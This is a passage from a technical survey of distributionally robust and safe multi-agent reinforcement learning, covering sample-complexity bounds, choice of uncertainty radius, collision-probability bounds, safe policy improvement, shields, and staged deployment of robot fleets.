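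*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) presents RoMEX, a method that learns robust equilibria using only play in the training environment. It allows neural networks and other general value functions, and it handles uncertainty sets based on total variation, KL or chi-square divergence, provided the worst case involves no unseen outcomes. In a simulated game, its policies withstood changes in the transitions much better than those of a non-robust version.

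RoMEX's regret bound contains a coefficient for the difficulty of exploration instead of the numbers of states and joint actions. However, Farhat and colleagues prove that for robust Nash equilibria, the regret over K episodes can be at least of the order of √(K × A₁ × … × Aₙ). In such games, the coefficient or another part of RoMEX's bound has to be large when there are many joint actions.

### The standard set without the product

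Farhat and colleagues suggested that the product of the action counts might be unavoidable, because finding the worst environment seems to require knowing all the transitions. In November 2026, Wang, a coauthor of that work, showed that it can be avoided for robust coarse correlated equilibria when a generative model is available. The result applies to the standard total variation sets, one for each joint action, with any radii.

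The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, the agents play a one-step game over many rounds:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. The generative model returns a batch of n next states for the resulting joint action only.
3. Each agent computes the robust backup of this batch with its own radius and next-state values.
4. Each agent adjusts the probability of the action it has just played.

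A batch is necessary because the total variation backup isn't linear, so no estimate from a single next state is right on average for all transition probabilities. Wang proves that the average error with a batch of n next states is at most (range of next-state values)/(2√n), regardless of the number of states, so there is no need to estimate every transition probability accurately. All the agents can use the same batch.

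The method needs about S A_max H⁵ D⁴/ε⁴ samples. In the ten-agent example this is 500 billion, a twentieth of DR-NVI's 10 trillion. With five actions per agent, the new bound is lower than DR-NVI's for nine or more agents at ε = 1, and for twelve or more at ε = 0.1. It is still far from practical, since including its constants and requiring 99% confidence raises the ten-agent figure to about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ samples, which would take 56 years to collect at a million samples a second. The agents also need a shared random signal after deployment, because the learned policy is a mixture over the rounds of play.

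| Method | Uncertainty set | Robust equilibrium | Access to data | Growth with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | total variation, per joint action | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | generative model | product |
| Robust-Q-FTRL | total variation, fictitious | coarse correlated | generative model | sum |
| Jiao and Li | contamination, per joint action | coarse correlated; Nash in two-player zero-sum games | generative model | sum |
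| MORNAVI | total variation or KL, per joint action | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | play | product |
| Gai and Shi | total variation, fictitious | coarse correlated | generative model, or play in adversarial environments | through the number of features; also the largest count in play |
| Wang | total variation, per joint action | coarse correlated | generative model | largest count |

For offline data, Wang cites a method by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) that finds robust Nash equilibria. Its bound contains the sum of the action counts, multiplied by a robust version of the unilateral concentrability coefficient.

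### Choosing the radius

All these guarantees depend on a radius that the designer must choose. The set may not contain the true game if the radius is too small, but with too large a radius the planner passes up good opportunities in order to avoid unlikely dangers. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) notes that in the extreme case the planner considers only the worst possible outcome.

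The contamination model illustrates this excessive caution. Robust planning under this model produces the same policies as ordinary planning with a discount factor of γ(1−R). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about nine. Suppose a robot must choose between a reward of 1 now and 5 after 20 steps. The later reward is worth 4.1 in ordinary planning but only 0.5 in robust planning, so the robust planner takes the immediate reward.

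Practical knowledge can also be hard to express as a radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives the example of customer demand when the designer knows only how far the average rate might be off. Suppose a model assumes that packages arrive at random at an average of 10 per minute, and the true average is between 10 and 12. A KL radius of 0.19 is enough to include every average in that range. Under the model, no package arrives in about one minute in 22,000, but the same set also contains an environment in which this happens in about 3% of minutes. The planner would have to prepare for stoppages that nobody had reason to expect.

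The paper's alternative is a set of mixtures of a few plausible environments, such as different seasonal patterns of demand. The set is larger the more these environments differ, so the designer doesn't need to choose a radius. Nine demand patterns like those in Amazon's chute simulations could define such a set. The guarantee then fails if the real demand doesn't match any mixture of them.

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the designer can calculate the radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests adjusting it to how often each transition was observed. In the three-state game used earlier to count samples, 1,000 samples for each state and joint action justify a radius of 0.068 with 99% confidence, and 100,000 justify 0.0068. Planning with such a set is a form of the pessimism used with offline data. For one agent, *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on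 Borel spaces* (2026) derives a sample size and radius that achieve any desired accuracy and confidence. These calculations cover only estimation error, not changes after the data were collected, such as a floor becoming more slippery.

Another approach is to calibrate the uncertainty set on held-out cases. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) builds sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability and shapes them to be tight in the directions that matter for the decision. The method is for single decisions, not games, and assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, an assumption that may not hold under a new joint policy.

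Choosing a very small radius to avoid overly cautious policies removes most of the protection. An online method by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoids dependence on the product of the agents' action counts, but *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* criticises it for limiting the radius to the larger of ε/(SH²) and p_min/H, where p_min is a minimum probability. With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps, ε = 1 and p_min = 0.01, the radius can be at most 0.001.

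A designer can also compute the robust value for several radii. At the junction, the policy's robust value is 8.2 for a radius of 0.1, 7.3 for 0.2 and 5.5 for 0.4. If the operator needs a value of at least 6, the policy meets that requirement for any radius up to 0.34, which corresponds to the path being clear at least 56% of the time. The operator can check that percentage against records from the real junction.

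## Using the bounds to decide on deployment

Deciding what discounted value would make a policy safe enough is hard. A warehouse operator can more easily decide that robots may collide in at most one run in a hundred. The bounds also cover limits like this one, because we can score a run 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is then the probability of a collision.

### From transition error to collision probability

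Lobel and Parr's overlap argument works for whole runs as well as for single states. After T steps, the probabilities that the learned model and the true game give to the possible runs still have an overlap of at least (1−d)ᵀ. Only the rest can make an event more likely in one than in the other:

| Pr(event; M) − Pr(event; M̂) | ≤ 1 − (1−d)ᵀ

With 100 steps and an error of at most 0.001 per step, the difference is at most 9.5 percentage points. If the model predicts collisions in 0.5% of runs, the true figure could be as high as 10%. If ten robots each add an error of 0.001 to every step, the difference can reach 63 points. To keep it below one point, the total error per step has to be about 0.0001, or 0.00001 per robot.

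This bound treats every wrong prediction as if it decided whether the robots collide. We can tighten it in the same way as the bound on the value gap. Let d_c be the model's largest error in the probability of a collision at the next step. Let B be the largest difference in later collision risk, according to the model, between two states in which no collision has happened yet. The two collision probabilities then differ by at most T(d_c + dB). With d = 0.001, d_c = 0.0001 and B = 0.02, the bound falls from 9.5 percentage points to 1.2. We can compute B by simulation, but we have to estimate d_c from real data.

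### Comparison with real trials

Suppose the operator runs the new joint policy 300 times in the real warehouse and sees no collision. If the collision probability per run is p, the probability of this result is (1−p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 1%. After n runs without a collision, the limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 collision-free runs. A single collision in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

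This calculation doesn't depend on the number of robots or the accuracy of any model. At 100 steps each, the 300 runs contain 30,000 steps. Showing that the chance of a collision is at most 0.0001 in a single state under a single joint action would take the same number of records, all without a collision. The model-based bound requires that accuracy for every combination of state and joint action, while the trial requires it only on average over the runs that occur.

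But the trial's limit holds only for the joint policy, run length and conditions that the operator tested, and only if the runs are independent. Three hundred runs on one quiet night share the same floor and load, and perhaps an undetected fault. Testing several candidates and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence. With 20 candidates, each needs about 600 runs instead of 300 to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

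A model gives stronger evidence than direct testing when the operator has many policies to compare, because one accurate model covers all of them and their unilateral deviations. It also helps with very rare events whose causes we can test separately. Suppose a crash requires a sensor fault and a brake fault in the same run. About 3,000 fault-free tests of each part bound its fault probability at one in 1,000. If the faults are independent, the crash probability is then at most one in a million, with 90% confidence overall. Direct testing would take about three million runs to establish this. The bound would not hold if the faults could share a cause, such as a power cut that disables both parts.

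When the operator is evaluating one fixed policy, there are many robots, and the model is a neural network, real trials will usually give the tighter bound, provided the operator can tolerate a failure during the trials.

### What to measure

To use the bounds, the operator needs to know the model's error and the data's coverage, both for the new joint policy and for each agent's deviations from it. Held-out data usually come from the old policy, and training may have led the new one to exploit model errors that rarely appear in those data. Recordings of the new policy are the most informative test data, so some supervised use has to come before the evidence is complete.

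Even with these recordings, we usually cannot measure a neural network's worst-case total variation error, because the maximum includes states that nobody has recorded. In a large state space, each recorded state also tends to occur only once, with a single next state. If the model gave a clear path a probability of 0.8 and the path was clear, we learn very little about whether 0.8 was right. Averaging the log-likelihood over many records helps to compare two models, but the average also includes the environment's randomness, so a poor score may come from a bad model or an unpredictable floor.

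A critic like the one in Dann and colleagues' method gives a lower limit on the model's error. If it correctly classifies 55% of an equal mixture of real and simulated next states, the average total variation error is at least 0.1. If it does no better than guessing, the model may be accurate or the critic may be weak. With an average error of 0.001, even a perfect critic would be right only 50.05% of the time, and it would take about four million test cases to distinguish this from guessing.

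It is more practical to compare how often a few important events occur, such as near misses or emergency stops. If the model predicts a near miss in 5% of runs and the robots have near misses in 36 of 300 real runs (12%), the model is clearly wrong, even if its likelihood is good. Agreement on near misses is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model is right about collisions.

A simulator and the real system can also differ in more than their transitions. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Noisy sensors fall under observations and late commands under actions. The simulation lemma accounts for these only if the state and the transition error d include them.

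### Certificates from logged play

For games in which each agent acts once, Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, compute an upper limit on the equilibrium gap directly from logs. Their method needs to know how likely each joint action was when the logs were made. It has five steps:

1. Fit several payoff models to half of the logs. In the simplest, each agent's action has a separate effect. In the others, pairs or triples of actions can interact.
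2. Compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of each model and mix it half and half with the logged play.
3. List the resulting joint policies and, for each one, every switch by a single agent to a fixed action.
4. Use the other half of the logs to find an upper limit on each model's squared prediction error for every item on the list.
5. Return no answer if the logs cannot contain some of the listed joint actions, or if the limits are too wide. Otherwise choose the simplest model whose worst error limit is close to the lowest.

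The true equilibrium gap of the chosen joint policy is then at most

(gap in the fitted model) + √(error limit for the joint policy) + √(largest error limit for a deviation)

These are the same three brackets as in the equilibrium argument, but they use measured errors for particular joint policies instead of the worst-case error. If the gap in the fitted model is 0.02 and the two limits are 0.0025 and 0.01, the certified gap is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.17.

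Wang and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial three-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It returned a certificate for 92% of the datasets whose source could produce all the listed joint actions, and for none of the others. The median certificate was 0.27, and all were above 0.05. The true gap was typically a little over a quarter of the certified gap.

The method became much less useful as the number of players grew. In a set of congestion games, where agents share resources that get slower with use, the method returned a certificate for 98% of datasets with three players, 74% with five and 46% with eight. The share of all datasets with a certified gap of at most 0.3 fell from 90% to 57% and then 15%.

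The 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of all datasets lead to a false certificate. If the method returned a certificate for only a tenth of the datasets, up to half of those certificates could be false. The method also doesn't extend easily to Markov games, which have too many policies to list.

### Doing no worse than the current policy

An operator who already has a working policy may accept a weaker guarantee. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy that, with high probability, has a value no lower than the current policy's value minus a permitted loss ζ. This is easier to guarantee than closeness to the best possible policy, because the data came from the current policy and therefore cover it.

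The best-known method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where the baseline is the current policy. It counts how often each action was recorded in each state and marks an action as uncertain in any state where it has fewer than N records. The new policy must choose each uncertain action as often as the baseline does. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value in the learned model. Suppose a robot's current policy at a junction is to go 70% of the time, wait 20% and take a detour 10%, and only the detour, with three records, is uncertain. The new policy keeps the detour at 10% and gives the other 90% to going or waiting, whichever has the higher estimated value.

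Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, state the guarantee for one agent in a form equivalent to

V(new; M) ≥ V(old; M) + (improvement in the model) − E

where E = (4/(1−γ)²) × √((2/N) × ln(8S²A²/δ)), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the model predicts an improvement larger than E, the new policy is better with probability at least 1−δ.

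For a problem with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and 90% confidence, the original analysis of SPIBB requires about 100 million records of each state-action pair to limit E to 2 out of a possible 20. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this to about 21 million by describing each transition as a series of yes-or-no outcomes ("Was it the first state? If not, was it the second?"). A more exact calculation of the error lowers the number further, but it stays above 10 million.

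Designers therefore choose N by hand, often setting it to a few hundred or less. With N = 200 and values capped at 20, the formula gives E = 647, so the guarantee is vacuous. SPIBB can still be a sensible precaution. In 1,000 repetitions on each of three benchmarks, the worst runs of ordinary planning in the learned model performed well below the old policy for several dataset sizes, and SPIBB was more reliable.

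For a cooperative team with one planner, the actions in these formulas are joint actions. With ten robots, nearly all of the 9.8 million joint actions would be uncertain, and the new joint policy would hardly differ from the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* uses independence between parts of the environment to reduce the data a single agent needs. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to teams whose transitions and values split into local parts.

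The method of Bianchi and colleagues searches ahead from the current state by simulating possible continuations. To choose a joint action without listing them all, it uses either variable elimination, which optimises over the agents one at a time, or Max-Plus, in which neighbouring agents exchange estimates of what each choice is worth. Bianchi and colleagues add constraints on the local actions to both, so that the chosen joint action meets the safety criteria. They tested the method on managing a computer network and on deliveries by several drones, in domains too large for earlier methods.

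Safe improvement concerns the team's common reward. If the agents have separate rewards, the guarantee would have to hold for each agent, and even then one agent might gain a lot by deviating.

### Conservative values for large teams

Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action directly from the data, without a learned model. It adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the new policy prefers but the data rarely contain. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this penalty becomes enormous if we treat a team as one agent.

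For agent i, let Dᵢ be the average of (new probability)/(logged probability) over the actions that its new policy chooses, minus 1. If the agents acted independently in the logs, the penalty for the whole team is proportional to

(1 + D₁) × (1 + D₂) × … × (1 + Dₙ) − 1

Suppose each of ten agents chose uniformly among five actions in the logs and always takes one fixed action under the new policy. Then each Dᵢ is 4, and the team's penalty is 5¹⁰ − 1, or about 9.8 million. The counterfactual version, CFCQL, changes one agent's action at a time and leaves the others' actions as recorded. Its penalty is a weighted average of the Dᵢ, which is 4 here.

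The guarantee assumes that each agent's logged probability of every action is at least ε in every state. The loss compared with the best joint policy is then at most

(α/(1−γ)) × (1/ε − 1) + sampling error

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For the joint version, 1/εⁿ replaces 1/ε. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the first term is 4 out of 100 for CFCQL, however many agents there are. For the joint version with ten agents it is about 9.8 million. Shao and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the new joint policy can fall below the one that produced the data, and CFCQL's limit is better once the team is large enough.

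The bound can still depend on the number of agents through the sampling error, which the theorem treats as a constant. In the example, the new joint action appears on average once in 9.8 million records of a state. A milder penalty helps only if the records of other joint actions provide information about this one, as they do when each agent contributes to the reward separately. The condition on ε also excludes logs in which two robots always wait.

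In tests on a StarCraft map with six agents and expert records, CFCQL won 70% of games, the joint version won none, and a policy that imitated the records won 60%. On another map, with five agents and records of mixed quality, CFCQL won 76%, the joint version 1% and imitation 21%. The training data and tests came from the same game. For real use, Shao and colleagues advise human supervision and limits on the policy's options.

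### Shields and shared parameters

If the current policy is dangerous, a new policy that is no worse may be dangerous too. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a shield, a rule that removes risky actions before planning starts. They use the data to compute an interval for every transition probability. For each action, they then find the probability of entering an unsafe state or never reaching a target, assuming the worst environment within these intervals and the best possible behaviour afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability is at or above a limit θ.

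With high probability, every action that the shield allows also meets the limit θ in the true environment. The risk over a whole run can still exceed θ. For example, an action with a 0.9% chance of a crash meets a limit of 1% if the robot could behave safely from then on. A policy that takes such an action at each of 100 steps has about a 60% chance of crashing.

The method requires a list of the unsafe states and of all possible transitions, though not their probabilities. It protects against unlikely failures on the list but not against a kind of failure that the designer left out. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 possible transitions, it takes about 50,000 records of a given state and action to establish with 90% confidence that a failure absent from those records has at most a 1% chance of occurring. A statistical method that uses the absence of failures would need fewer than 1,000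 records.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments on each of four single-agent benchmarks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest benchmark, a maze with two moving ghosts, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. The experiments used SPIBB with thresholds of three or seven records, far below the threshold its guarantee requires.

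Pooling records also reduces the amount of data needed. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, combine the counts of transitions that the designer knows have the same probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip equally often in every aisle, for example, records from all aisles contribute to one estimate. They also discard, without using any data, any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst. Each technique reduced the data needed about a hundredfold on some benchmarks.

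With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many places at once. Some runs ended with policies that performed worse than the old policy, and the drops were larger with pooling than without it. The drops stayed within the permitted loss only because thresholds of 200 or 1,000 records permit very large losses. If all the robots in a fleet shared one estimate of wheel slip, for example, an error in that estimate could affect every robot.

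### A test with two real robots

Few studies apply a simulation lemma to several physical robots. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, trained a joint policy for two wheeled vehicles in a simulator and ran it on real ones without further training. They make the real transitions resemble the simulated ones. The policy chooses among simple commands, such as moving 20 cm ahead or turning by 0.15 radians, and a feedback controller on each vehicle corrects the motion until the command has its intended effect. Before every step, one vehicle waits until both are ready, then signals to move.

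This worked well for the movements themselves. A 20 cm command moved the real vehicles 19.4 cm on average, compared with 13.4 to 14.5 cm under three other transfer methods. The researchers then ran each method ten times on each of four tasks: reaching random goals, crossing a field of obstacles, passing a narrow gate and finding a way through a maze. The table gives totals for the 40 runs.

| Method | Successes | Collisions | Out of time |
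|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Randomised simulator physics (DR) | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Adaptation to recent motion (RMA) | 21 | 6 | 13 |
| Adaptation with a predictive model (HIM) | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The advantage over the other methods is clear, but the evidence for safety is limited. With no collisions in 40 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a collision per run is 7% for this mixture of tasks. For any single task, which had ten runs, the limit is 26%.

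The theory in the paper adds little to this. It uses the Wasserstein form of the simulation lemma, γL_Vε/(1−γ), where ε is the largest expected distance between the simulated and real next states and L_V again limits how fast the value changes. Liu and colleagues never calculate the bound. If we take γ = 0.99 and use the average shortfall of 6 mm for ε, it is about 0.6 × L_V. The reward for progress is 2 per metre, and if L_V were also 2, the bound would be 1.2. But the penalty for a collision is 5, so where a 6 mm difference determines whether the vehicles touch, L_V is above 800 and the bound is about 500. The lemma explains why accurate movements help, but the evidence for the policy comes from the 40 runs.

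### A sequence of checks

These results suggest a sequence of steps for a team that wants to deploy a trained joint policy. The right-hand column separates what the theorems prove from what the team has to judge.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the failure event, the length of a run and the highest acceptable probability | Judgement |
| 2. Compare the simulator's observations, delays and rewards with the real system's | Judgement |
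| 3. Check whether the data cover the joint policy and each agent's deviations | Proved: if even one deviation may be missing, no guarantee on the equilibrium gap holds for all games |
| 4. Fix the joint policy, then bound its value and equilibrium gap with data not used in training | Proved, if the error limits are valid and the records representative |
| 5. Search for failures and profitable deviations, in the model and in controlled real tests | A failure in a real test is proof of a problem; finding none is judgement |
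| 6. Run supervised trials | Proved for the tested policy and conditions, if the runs are independent |
| 7. Release in stages, collect new data and repeat steps 3 to 6 | Each limit is proved under its own assumptions; the size of the stages is judgement |

Doing step 3 before step 4 saves effort, since no calculation can make up for a missing deviation. In step 4, the team can also compute the robust value for several radii, as in the junction example. If the bounds are too loose to be useful, as they often will be for a neural network, the decision depends mainly on steps 5 and 6.

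A staged release limits the harm from a mistake that the earlier steps missed. Suppose the old policy causes a collision in 0.1% of runs, and trials support a bound of 1% for the new policy. Using the new policy in one run out of ten keeps the average collision rate at or below 0.19% while the operator collects more evidence. If there are four stages and the operator wants 95% confidence in all of them together, each stage needs about 440 runs without a collision to support a bound of 1%, compared with 300 for a single stage.

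Running the same robots for more hours adds to the existing evidence, but adding robots creates a new joint policy, so every increase in fleet size needs its own trials. Two robots form one pair, while ten form 45. Even if each pair's collision risk stayed at or below 1%, the fleet's risk could be as high as 45%, and crowding may increase the risk for each pair.

Each stage also produces the missing data. Three hundred runs of 100 steps give 30,000 transitions under the new joint policy, so the team can measure the model's average error in the states this policy reaches. The term for the difference between the old and new policies then disappears from the bound by Luo and colleagues. The recordings still contain no deviations unless the team arranges some. The team can let one robot at a time follow a different policy in a few supervised runs, as the VMG method does during training, but it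 can't do this with a competitor's robots.

The team should compare every later version with the original policy as well as with the latest one. If each of five updates may lose 2 out of 20 compared with its predecessor, the fifth may be worth 10 less than the original. The team should also restart the checks when another company updates its robots, because the earlier trials depended on how those robots behaved.
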